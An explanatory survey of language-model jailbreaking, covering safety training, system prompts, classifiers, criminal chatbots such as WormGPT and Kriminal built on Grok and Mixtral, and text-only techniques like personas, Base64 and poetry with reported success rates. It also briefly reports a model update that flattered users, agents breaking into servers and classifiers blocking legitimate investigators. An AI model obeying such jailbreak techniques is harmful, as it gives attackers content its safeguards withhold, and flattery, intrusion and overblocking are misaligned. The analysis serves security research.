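# Jailbreaking of open and commercial language models: what security researchers have found

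## What is a jailbreak, and what does it get past?

A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes a language model produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as working malware or instructions for making a nerve agent. A safeguard is any measure against harmful output, whether the developer trains it into the model or places it around the model. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the first iPhone, released in 2007, whose owners broke the manufacturer's restrictions to install software of their choice. Jailbreaking a phone took special tools, but people often jailbreak a language model just by writing to it.

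Security researchers use a tighter definition because they need to count successes. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) start with a harmful request P that a model would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T to P and sends the result, T(P), to the model M, which returns a response R = M(T(P)). A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, then decides whether R fulfils P. The judge does not see T(P), because the transformation may have made the original request unrecognisable. Under this definition, an attack that avoids a refusal counts as a success only if the response delivers what the attacker originally wanted.

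### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network that uses billions of numbers, called weights, to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a stretch of text. The model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. In pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

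Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because both occur on web pages. The prediction objective does not favour declining a request. The model also acquires most of its knowledge at this stage, and that knowledge is hard to remove later, according to studies cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Developers filter some dangerous material from the data beforehand, but what the model learns from the rest stays in the weights.

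Turning a base model into an assistant takes further training, because predicting web text is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of this training, which the researchers carried out on GPT-3 at OpenAI. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called instruction tuning. Next, the contractors ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 generated answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3's weights towards higher scores. The last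 two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The effect was large for so little data. The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But a model trained to follow instructions doesn't necessarily refuse harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues measured about 25% fewer toxic outputs than from GPT-3 when the prompt asked the model to be respectful. The improvement came partly from the model following that instruction, and it would follow an instruction to be disrespectful just as well.

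Safety fine-tuning fills that gap by training a model, after pretraining, to refuse harmful requests. It can use the same tools: developers collect harmful requests, demonstrate refusals, and reward refusing over complying. Xu and colleagues note that this appeals to developers because the protection is in the model's own parameters, needs no other system at the time of use, and adds almost no computation to each answer. But the training only shifts probabilities, so that a refusal becomes the most likely continuation when a request resembles those in the training set. It does not add a rule for a program to look up or remove the model's knowledge of chemistry.

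### What developers put around the model

Few people use a language model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from the system that a company builds on it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Two of these added parts matter most for jailbreaks.

A jailbreak may get past a system prompt or a safety classifier. A system prompt is a set of instructions that an operator places before the user's messages to set the model's role and rules. A bank might use one to keep a chatbot on the subject of banking. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller system that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

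A system prompt is text, and the model reads it in the same sequence of tokens as everything else. Vendors publish an order of authority for the different kinds of text, which the survey *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises from several companies' documents. Safety training and the developer's hard rules come first, followed by the platform's system prompt, then the operator's, then the user's message. Retrieved documents, web pages and tool outputs have no authority. This order is not a standard, and no mechanism inside the model enforces it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model has no separate categories for instructions and data and only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt more weight, but this only makes the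 model more likely to follow it.

A classifier stands outside all this. It can block an answer whatever the main model has generated, so an attacker who has got the model to comply may still have the classifier to deal with. (Classifiers make mistakes too, and attackers look for them.)

### One request, two paths

Suppose someone asks a closed model, which people can reach only through its developer's or a partner's service, how to make a nerve agent. The company may have checked who holds the account, and an input classifier may screen the request. If the request gets through, software combines it with the system prompt and sends both to the model, whose safety fine-tuning makes a refusal likely. Some systems can also steer or interrupt the answer while the model is generating it. An output classifier may then check the answer before the user sees it. Xu and colleagues place defences at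 these five positions: before the model, in the system prompt, in the weights, during generation and after it. To get a harmful answer, the user has to get past every defence the company has installed.

Outsiders cannot see these layers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as an entire hidden procedure, which may include processing before and after one or more language models. A researcher who receives a refusal from such a service usually cannot tell which layer produced it, and one who gets a harmful answer has gotten past the combination of layers in use that day.

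The company can also act after the event. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. It could do this because the traffic ran through its own systems. A company can also withdraw a model. As an example of what a closed service permits, Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's return to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

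Safeguards of this sort can also block legitimate work, because they act on text and cannot detect the purpose behind it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Hugging Face's investigators tried to reverse-engineer the attack with advanced closed models. CBS News reports that the safeguards wrongly classified the work as an attack and blocked it, and the investigators turned to open-weight models.

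When a user sends the same request to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change, the model runs on a machine the user controls. There is no account and no log that a developer could inspect. The user writes the system prompt or leaves it empty. The developer may have published a classifier alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch it off, which Casper and colleagues call trivial. The only safeguard left is the safety fine-tuning, which is stored in the weights file on the user's disk.

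Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with open weights the safeguards are "effectively meaningless". He is right about filters outside the model, but his claim is too strong for trained refusals. Most open models have had some safety training, as Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, says in the same article, and an unmodified copy will refuse many requests. But anyone who downloads a model can modify it, and the developer cannot take the copy back. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimated that open-weight models lag the leading closed models by less than a year.

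When a company hosts an open-weight model and adds its own classifiers, its customers face much the same obstacles as customers of a closed service. A wrapper is a service that adds its own system prompt to users' messages and passes them to someone else's model, so its operator's instructions carry more authority than an ordinary user's. Criminals have also operated wrappers, selling chatbots called "WormGPT" that ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral.

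### Three levels of access

What an attacker can do depends on how much of the model he can reach.

An attacker who can only send text to a model and read its replies has what security researchers call black-box access. Anyone with an account has this access, and it is enough for most of the attacks in the survey by Xu and colleagues. The attacker can use refusals to learn which wordings fail, then revise the message and try again. He can automate this process with a second language model, or practice on a different model before trying the target. All of the service's safeguards still apply, and the company can monitor his attempts.

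A fine-tuning service gives an attacker more access. Some developers of closed models let customers upload examples and then train a private copy of the model on them. The customer never holds the weights, but the examples change them, and the model's refusals depend on those weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists a case in which Zhan and colleagues used a closed model's fine-tuning service to remove the protections that RLHF had given it. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies on tampering with safeguards used such services. The developer can still inspect the uploaded examples, keep its classifiers running around the altered copy, and close the account.

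An attacker who has the full weights is no longer subject to that control. The attacker can calculate how each small change to the input would alter the probability of a given answer, and let an algorithm search for an input that works. Xu and colleagues call this white-box access. The attacker can also leave the input alone and change the model, by training it further or editing the weights directly. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so safeguards built into public weights can at best make their removal slow and expensive.

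Studies differ in which of these powers they give the attacker. Xu and colleagues let their attacker see the weights but not train the model, because they wanted to measure weaknesses in the model's own behaviour. That choice suits their purpose, but their results don't show how well an open-weight model resists someone willing to retrain it. Success rates from attacks that use only text also shouldn't be ranked alongside those from attacks that use the weights.

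### Prompt injection, and models that never refused

Jailbreaking and prompt injection are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably, as the software developer Willison (2024) complained on his blog. Prompt injection puts hostile instructions in the material that a model reads. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in his CV instructing the model to approve him, and it does. The recruiter ends up with a bad candidate rather than dangerous knowledge, and safety fine-tuning doesn't help him because a developer wouldn't train a model to refuse to approve a CV.

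Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target. It goes against the model's own safety training to get content that the training withholds. An injection is defined by its method, in which the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Making a translation tool write code is an injection and breaks only the operator's rules. Sending a harmful request dressed up as a story to a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is no instruction to override. The attacker may type the injected text himself, which is direct injection, or plant it in a web page, email or document that the model will later read, which is indirect injection. The user is usually the victim of an indirect injection but the attacker in a jailbreak.

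One attack can be both an injection and a jailbreak. A planted document may carry text that first takes control of an assistant and then breaks its safety training. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats these as successive stages, with injection as the way in and jailbreaking as the step that frees the model from its limits. Its definition of jailbreaking differs slightly from that of Damianakis and Psounis. It includes any escape from what the system prompt forbids, while they would call the breach of an operator's rule an injection. The difference matters mostly when counting jailbreaks. Persuading a chatbot to swear despite its operator's ban would count under the *Kill Chain* definition but not under Damianakis and Psounis's.

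Some models answer harmful requests because they have no safeguards in place. A base model has had no safety fine-tuning, so getting a harmful answer from it doesn't involve a jailbreak. Other models had safeguards that someone removed. Casper and colleagues describe thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable the safeguards, and some fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Once one person has done this, later users need no skill to get harmful answers. Someone chatting with a bot on a criminal forum cannot tell from its answers whether it is a base model, an altered copy or a commercial model behind a wrapper. The difference matters to anyone trying to shut the bot down, because a company can cut off the wrapper's account but nobody can recall an altered copy.

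## What did researchers find behind the chatbots sold as WormGPT?

"WormGPT" is a brand name that several sellers have used since 2023 for chatbots they advertise to criminals as free of restrictions. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, examined two of these bots for Cato Networks, a network security company, and concluded that neither seller had built his own model. One bot ran on Grok and the other on Mixtral. Researchers at other companies have since examined similar products and mostly found existing models from legitimate developers under new names, though how sure they can be varies a lot by product.

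### The original WormGPT

The first WormGPT was a fine-tuned model, if its creator told the truth. According to Simonovich, a developer who called himself "Last" reportedly started on it in February 2023, announced it in March on Hack Forums, a popular underground forum, and released it there in June. He used GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI had published in 2021. GPT-J came out a year before Ouyang and colleagues described how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, so it probably had few refusals to remove. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that he claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J on malicious data, which allegedly included malware code, write-ups of software exploits and templates for phishing messages, fake messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money.

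A WormGPT subscription cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000. On 8 August 2023 the journalist Brian Krebs identified the man behind the alias in a published story. WormGPT closed the same day, after about two months on sale, and its makers blamed the publicity. Cato Networks (2024) later said its introduction had disappointed cybercriminals, but by then the name was famous. Imitators advertised FraudGPT, EvilGPT and other tools, and some reused the name WormGPT.

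### Two bots on Telegram

On 26 October 2024 a user called "xzin0vich" advertised a new WormGPT on BreachForums, a site that criminals keep reviving after police take it down, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. Customers talked to the bot through the messaging app Telegram and paid a subscription or a one-time fee. The seller's Telegram channel had about 7,500 members. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*, the advertisement offered information on how cyberattacks work and how to defend against them, and disclaimed all legal responsibility for what customers did with it. On 25 February 2025 a user called "keanu" advertised another WormGPT on the same forum.

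Simonovich wanted to know whether criminals had begun to train their own models. He gained access to both Telegram bots (he doesn't say how) and asked each one who it was. He then asked each for a phishing email and a PowerShell script that would collect login credentials from a Windows 11 computer. Both bots complied with the two harmful requests. He doesn't report testing whether the scripts worked.

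Simonovich used jailbreaks on the bots themselves to find out what they ran on. According to CyberScoop, he got past the keanu bot's instructions to keep its system prompt secret and read the first 200 tokens that the model had processed, which identified it as Grok. After a few days he extracted the bot's system prompt, and a few days later a different one. He concluded that the bot was a wrapper on Grok, which the seller reached through xAI's API, the interface paying developers use to access the model. The system prompt included a character for Grok to play and an instruction to disregard its restrictions.

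The xzin0vich bot also revealed its system prompt, which included an instruction not to answer as the standard Mixtral model and to stay in "WormGPT mode". When Simonovich prompted it further, the bot produced two figures about its own architecture that match Mixtral's. He judged "with high confidence" that it ran on Mixtral.

He told The Record that he had not found a vulnerability in either model. The sellers had used system prompts to get the models to ignore their safety training.

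### How strong is the evidence?

Simonovich's evidence is text that the bots produced when pressed. He did not report seeing a server, a bill or any network traffic from either operation. A bot's account of itself is weak evidence because a language model generates it from its training and its prompt, and a seller can write any name into the prompt.

The Grok finding is still probably right, because the seller had a reason to hide it. A seller who wants customers to believe they are getting a special criminal model gains little by planting the name of a product they could buy themselves, and this one had tried to keep his prompt secret. xAI could have settled the matter, because if Simonovich is right, every message to the bot passed through xAI's servers together with the seller's system prompt. But xAI did not reply to CyberScoop or to repeated requests from The Record, and Mistral did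 not reply to either outlet. CyberScoop wrote that the tools were "likely" built on the two commercial models.

The evidence for Mixtral is weaker, and the architectural figures the bot gave add little to it. Each layer of Mixtral contains several sub-networks called experts, and the model sends each token to two of them. The bot gave that figure and the number of key-value heads, which are part of the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. A language model can't count its own components by inspecting itself, and both numbers are public, so a different model could have learned them in training or a seller could have copied them into a prompt.

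The line in the system prompt is better evidence, because an instruction not to answer like the standard Mixtral makes little sense if the chatbot runs on another model. Simonovich considered whether the line was a leftover or had been planted to mislead, and rejected both because the figures also pointed to Mixtral. But the figures are weak evidence, so the line could still be left over from an earlier version. Mixtral is the most likely answer, though "high confidence" is a bit too strong.

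His claim about fine-tuning is weaker still. He wrote that the seller had "likely" also trained Mixtral on illicit data, but in his conclusion he wrote only "potentially". He describes no test for it. The obvious one would be to give an unmodified copy of Mixtral the same system prompt and requests and compare the answers. That would also help show how much difference the jailbreak made, since the seller hardly needed one if the unmodified model would have written the phishing email on request.

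The many articles about these chatbots add little confirmation of Cato's findings. The OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, collects more than a dozen of them, and most repeat what Cato reported. The entry classifies the harm as real and ongoing, but an AI system wrote that classification. Simonovich showed that the bots were for sale and answered his requests, but he did not document a victim.

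Some of the articles also disagree about the price. Simonovich gives prices of €60 to €100 a month, €550 a year and €5,000 for a private installation in his background on the 2023 tool, and Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025) takes them to be that tool's prices. CyberScoop and The Record give the same prices for the later tools. According to Information Security Buzz, the sellers of the two later bots kept their prices vague, which fits the lack of a price for either in Simonovich's report. CyberScoop attributes its figures to Simonovich, so he may have told its reporter something he left out of the report. But a mix-up seems more likely, because the figures are identical to those for the 2023 tool.

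### Kriminal, a reseller of Grok

Fourteen months later, researchers found a wrapper whose code revealed its suppliers. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, from Malwarebytes' business security arm, ThreatDown, describes Kriminal, a subscription chatbot that anyone can find through Google. Kriminal's operators told a cybercrime network that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

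ThreatDown's researchers read the JavaScript that Kriminal's website sends to visitors' browsers. It contained a list of suppliers, each with a link to the page where Kriminal's operators log in to buy more credit. The list described Grok as the main engine for all chats. It also named OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many models, as the route to Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 3.3 for specialised tasks. Another part of the code listed Anthropic's Claude as an option for long documents, at 15 cents a message instead of 10, but didn't show how Kriminal got access to it.

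The researchers then questioned the bot, much as Simonovich had. It said it was Grok 4, built by xAI, and revealed its system prompt, a single block that Kriminal adds to every request. ThreatDown treats these answers as suggestive only, because operators can make a bot say whatever they want. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) correctly notes that two methods point to Grok, while only the code points to Claude.

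Both methods point to the same supplier but to different versions. The code lists Grok 3 models, while the bot identified itself as Grok 4. Either the list was out of date or the bot was wrong, which is a good reason not to rely on what bots say about themselves. The code is much stronger evidence than anything Simonovich had, because it was meant for the operators' own use and contradicted their advertising.

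Kriminal's homepage claimed more than 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages. Nobody has verified these figures, but even if they are true, the business is small. Users would have sent an average of about eight messages each, and at 10 cents per message, all the messages would have brought in less than $2,000, not counting subscriptions.

### Products with less certain origins

*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, which researchers at the security company Sophos saw advertised on the Exploit forum on 24 August 2026. The seller claimed to have his own model with 120 billion parameters, but the researchers could not verify this. They thought, with low confidence, that Luciferus ran on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They asked the "Junior" tier for a simple remote access trojan, malware that gives an attacker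 control of someone else's computer. It replied with source code, which they did not run, and an explanation in Russian.

Sophos's researchers expect Luciferus to outlast jailbroken versions of ChatGPT and Claude because no vendor can patch it. Their reasoning holds if the seller runs an open-weight model on hardware he controls. But they have only low confidence in the link to Qwen, an open-weight model, so their forecast deserves no more than low confidence.

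WormGPT 4 went on sale around 27 September 2025, and no one outside its makers knows what model it runs on. When Unit 42 tested it, it wrote a script to encrypt all the PDF files on a Windows computer and a ransom note to go with it. Unit 42 calls WormGPT 4 "purpose-built" but also reports that its makers will neither confirm nor deny that they are just jailbreaking someone else's model. A lifetime subscription includes the full source code, which could be the code used to train a model or little more than a chat window and a system prompt.

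Unit 42 was similarly unsure whether KawaiiGPT, a free tool, is a custom-built model, as its creator claims, or a wrapper around an existing one. One of his weekly updates to users mentioned running costs and work involving "Grok / Claude", which would fit a wrapper but has several other possible explanations.

Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) ("Darknet sellers have begun passing off neural networks as special hacking AI") reports on a Russian study by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. The researchers found that a service called WormGPT ran on Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. The seller had promised viruses that change their own code to avoid detection, but the researchers found that he had made this up. Years after the first WormGPT closed, people were paying for another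 one built on a newer model of about the same size.

The service had more than 4,000 registered accounts, and about 200 of them paid. This is a useful correction to the membership figures that sellers and journalists quote, such as the 7,500 people in xzin0vich's Telegram channel. Many of them may only have been looking. (Some were presumably security researchers.)

| Product | Model behind it | Evidence | Reported price |
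|---|---|---|---|
| Original WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J | Reports of its origin; the creator's word for the fine-tuning | €60–100 a month |
| xzin0vich's WormGPT, 2024 | Probably Mixtral | One line of a leaked system prompt; public architectural figures | No reliable figure |
| keanu's WormGPT, 2025 | Probably Grok | The bot's own statement; leaked system prompts | No reliable figure |
| WormGPT 4, 2025 | Unknown | The makers' silence, according to Unit 42 | $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life |
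| Kriminal, 2026 | Grok, with others | The website's code; the bot's own statement | $12.99–99 a month, plus a free tier |
| Luciferus, 2026 | Possibly Qwen | A low-confidence assessment by Sophos | $35–75 a month on the forum, $22–47.14 on its website |
| WormGPT service in the Russian study | Mistral-7B | Findings reported by Vedomosti | No figure for this service |

### Who buys, and where

Sellers have copied the habits of ordinary software companies. Rapid7, another security company, reports that they sell subscriptions, offer private support channels, deliver through Telegram and run gated communities. It also says that many of the products are short-lived, deceptive or opportunistic rebrands. Oleg Skulkin of the Russian company BI.ZONE told Vedomosti that a standard subscription costs $20 to $50 a month and a premium one $200 to $350, while the most expensive offers reach $1,000 a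 month. He says most customers are beginners who don't want to jailbreak a model or run one on their own hardware. If the service with Mistral-7B charged standard prices, its 200 paying customers would bring in $4,000 to $10,000 a month.

Analysts differ on which kind of product dominates. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found that by the end of 2025 the market had settled on services that sell jailbroken access to commercial models, and that independent criminal models had not taken hold. Skulkin says that a seller's "own model" is usually a modified open-weight one. Both can be true, since Trend Micro's main point is that criminals rarely build models, which the later cases do not contradict. The sellers' target audience may be losing interest. ReliaQuest reports that forum users now discuss "dark" models less often than leading commercial models and uncensored open-weight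 ones, and a study described in Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* found that the "dark AI" products on crime forums had made little impact.

### Models that anyone can reach

Criminals can use a chatbot without buying one or owning a powerful computer, because some people run open-weight models on their own machines and leave them open to strangers, usually with a program called Ollama. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day search for such machines by the security company SentinelOne and Censys, a company that maps computers connected to the internet.

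The researchers found 175,108 machines in 130 countries over the whole period, but many were there only briefly. They saw 36% just once, while the 13% they saw more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. According to the summary, the persistent core was about 23,000 machines. Most ran models from a few families, led by Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. Nearly half advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or call other software, so a stranger might be able to make them do more than write text.

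At least 201 machines, or about one in 870, used standard system prompts that removed the model's restrictions, though the researchers could count only the prompts that the machines returned to them. The study also used a broader measure, according to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax. The researchers could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity, including hacking, fraud and harassment. These judgements are about the instructions and don't show how often anyone used the models to commit a crime.

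Most of these machines are therefore not criminal services. SentinelLABS warns that criminals can use them for free to produce spam, phishing messages or disinformation in bulk, while the owner pays for the electricity. No company would see the requests, and the criminals would not need a WormGPT subscription.

### What can a developer cut off?

A wrapper on a closed model relies on the developer's service for every answer. xAI can revoke a seller's API key and close his account, and since it receives the seller's system prompt with every message, it can also search for prompts of this kind. Simonovich told The Record that this would work in theory but could become a cat-and-mouse game. In his own investigation, the keanu bot's system prompt changed within days, which hints at the difficulty. A banned seller may also regain access with a brokered key, which Sophos has seen forum users offer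 for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because each of its suppliers sees only part of the business. The company that protects its website sees traffic without knowing what it is for, and the company that handles its cryptocurrency payments doesn't know what customers bought. This argument is much weaker for xAI, which supplies Kriminal's main model, because Kriminal adds its system prompt to every request. xAI therefore receives the instruction to drop all restrictions along with the customer's question. It could not have taken down the website, but it could have stopped Grok from answering, and the operators would have had to move their customers to another model. When Kriminal sends requests through OpenRouter, OpenRouter is the company that can close the account.

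xAI also has the contractual grounds to act. According to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026), Grok's acceptable use policy bans both jailbreaking and reselling its output. xAI had updated the policy on 14 August 2026, five days before ThreatDown published its report. When SiliconANGLE wrote its article, neither xAI nor Anthropic had said publicly whether it had closed any accounts behind Kriminal.

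The developer of an open-weight model such as Mixtral can't revoke a seller's access to it. But if the seller rents a server, the hosting company can close it, and if he pays another company to run the model, that company can cut him off. Simonovich did not establish which of these applied to xzin0vich. A seller who loses his host can install the same weights elsewhere and continue with the same product, which a wrapper's operator can't do after losing access to Grok.

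LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* describes a recent case outside cybercrime, in which a self-described National Socialist removed a model's safeguards, gave it a persona and sold it as a chatbot for $14.88, a number neo-Nazis use as a symbol. For exposed machines, there may be no hosting company to contact, since many are on home networks. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks behind 16% to 19% of the exposed machines, depending on the method, and concluded that no central action could turn off all the exposed machines.

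Reuters asked several developers about this problem for the story in Newsmax. Meta declined to discuss developers' responsibility for later misuse of open models, but pointed to its protective tools and responsible-use guide for Llama. Microsoft said it tests its models before release, including for use on exposed machines, and watches for misuse. Google and Anthropic did not answer.

A relabelled product is an ordinary model that a seller passes off as something special, like the WormGPT that was really Mistral-7B. What the model's developer can cut off depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight, but in either case the developer can't stop the seller's false claims. Closing one service doesn't stop others from using the name, and sellers have launched new WormGPTs since the first one closed in 2023. Customers are unlikely to stop them either. Nikita Pryamukhin, a malware analyst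 at the Russian security company Solar, told Vedomosti that someone who has bought a tool for cyberattacks would hardly go to the police to ask for his money back.

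## How do attackers get past safety training with text alone?

If Simonovich is right, the seller of one WormGPT bot got past Grok's safety fine-tuning using only a system prompt. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) had already found in *Jailbroken* that the position of such text can matter. They tested a persona from a public website of jailbreaks on OpenAI's GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. The persona worked on none of the requests as a user's message, but on 53% as a system prompt.

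Of the 34 published methods that Xu and colleagues list, 28 only require sending messages to the target, so most attackers don't need an operator's access. Studies usually measure such methods by their attack success rate, the share of either harmful requests or attempts that a judge counts as answered. If a request fails 99 times and succeeds once, its success rate is 100% when the study counts requests and 1% when it counts attempts.

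### Two failure modes

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, and most later work uses their terms. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. For example, the attacker can tell the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. Training favours obeying this harmless instruction, and a refusal seldom follows such an opening. This worked for 22% of the requests on GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the enthusiastic phrase with a plain greeting, the rate fell to 6%. Rules forbidding the usual vocabulary of a refusal worked for 25%, while the opposite rules worked for none.

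The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers an enormous variety of text, while safety fine-tuning uses a smaller and narrower set of examples. A model can therefore learn to read requests in forms it was never trained to refuse, and it answers them as it would any other request.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including a control that sent the request unchanged, on GPT-4 and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They labelled the answers by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. The rates below are shares of the 32 requests.

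| Method | Main failure mode | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | None | 3% | 0% |
| Enthusiastic opening | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on refusal vocabulary | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| Most successful public persona | Competing objectives | 75% | 0% |
| Request for an encyclopaedia article | Mismatched generalisation | 38% | 0% |
| Base64 encoding | Mismatched generalisation | 34% | 38% |
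| Largest combination | Both | 94% | 81% |

With 32 requests, a single answer changes a rate by three percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. The high rates for combinations are more reliable, because the researchers also tried the largest combination on 317 further requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. It worked for 93% of them on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude.

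Combining techniques helped even when one of them was useless alone. On Claude, an enthusiastic opening never worked, the ban on refusal vocabulary worked for 16% of requests and Base64 for 38%, but the three together worked for 66%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers a hypothesis that would explain this: each added technique takes the input further from anything in the safety examples, so a model that withstands several techniques separately may fail when they are combined. If so, a developer has to defend against every combination, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of techniques. For each of the 32 requests, at least one method worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude.

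Wei and colleagues could not inspect either model's training data or weights, and they describe their confirmation of the two explanations as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a prominent hypothesis and says researchers still don't understand well why safeguards fail under particular attacks. The swapped greeting and the inverted rules are good evidence for competing objectives, because each changes one thing and the effect disappears. The case for mismatched generalisation rests more on plausibility, since outsiders can't check which kinds of text a company left out of its safety examples. The explanations overlap, and many successful jailbreaks use both, but they are still the best way to organise the techniques.

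### Personas and respectable purposes

A persona attack tells the model to play a character who has no restrictions. The best-known example is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which ChatGPT users shared in many versions. Persona attacks rely on competing objectives. The more detailed the instructions for playing the character, the more a refusal conflicts with following them.

The most successful persona that Wei and colleagues tested worked for 97% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% on GPT-4. All the persona attacks failed on Claude v1.3, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. But Claude also refused a harmless question when the researchers put it inside the same role play, which suggests that it had learned to refuse the role-play format as much as the harmful content. It was also still vulnerable to the other techniques.

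An attacker can give a request a respectable purpose by saying the text is for a novel, a lesson or a research project. *Generalization Limits* classes such phrases under competing objectives, because they strengthen the case for helping. This kind of framing can also exploit mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues asked for the harmful content as a Wikipedia-style article, a format that a model has seen very often in pretraining but perhaps never in its safety examples. This worked for 38% of requests on GPT-4, or 50% when they also supplied a title, and again for none on Claude v1.3.

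Fictional and educational frames are harder to train against than personas because honest users need them. Novelists write about poisoners, and teachers explain how explosives work. Training a model to refuse every request with a fictional purpose would frustrate many writers, but otherwise the model has to guess which users are lying about their purpose.

### Encodings, languages and verse

Encoding attacks are the clearest case of mismatched generalisation. Base64 is a standard way of writing computer data as a string of ordinary characters. Large models learn it during pretraining, but a request in Base64 looks nothing like the requests in a safety dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand such requests. The attack worked for 3% of them, and for 91% the researchers could not classify the result as either an answer or a refusal. GPT-4 could read Base64, and the attack worked for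 34%. The more capable model was less safe here because its safety training did not cover its ability to read Base64.

Wei and colleagues expected this to happen again. When requests were written in a simpler cipher that replaces each letter with another, GPT-4's answers were unclear for 62% of them, but the researchers predicted that a later model might read the cipher easily. They concluded that larger models would not solve the problem and could make it worse. That holds only if the safety examples don't keep up with the model's abilities. Developers can add encoded requests to the training set, but only in encodings they have thought of.

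Translating a request into a rare language follows the same principle. A model may learn a language from a modest amount of web text without ever seeing a refusal in it. Developers had claimed that safety training carries over between languages, but Wei and colleagues thought the success of Base64 was a reason for caution about how far it does. They did not test plain translation among their 30 methods, so their results give no success rate for it.

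Rewriting a harmful request as a poem changes only its style, but can get it past safety training. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending in a harmful instruction. They sent each poem as a single message, with no follow-up, to 25 models from nine companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The poems worked in 62% of cases on average, and in over 90% for some companies' models.

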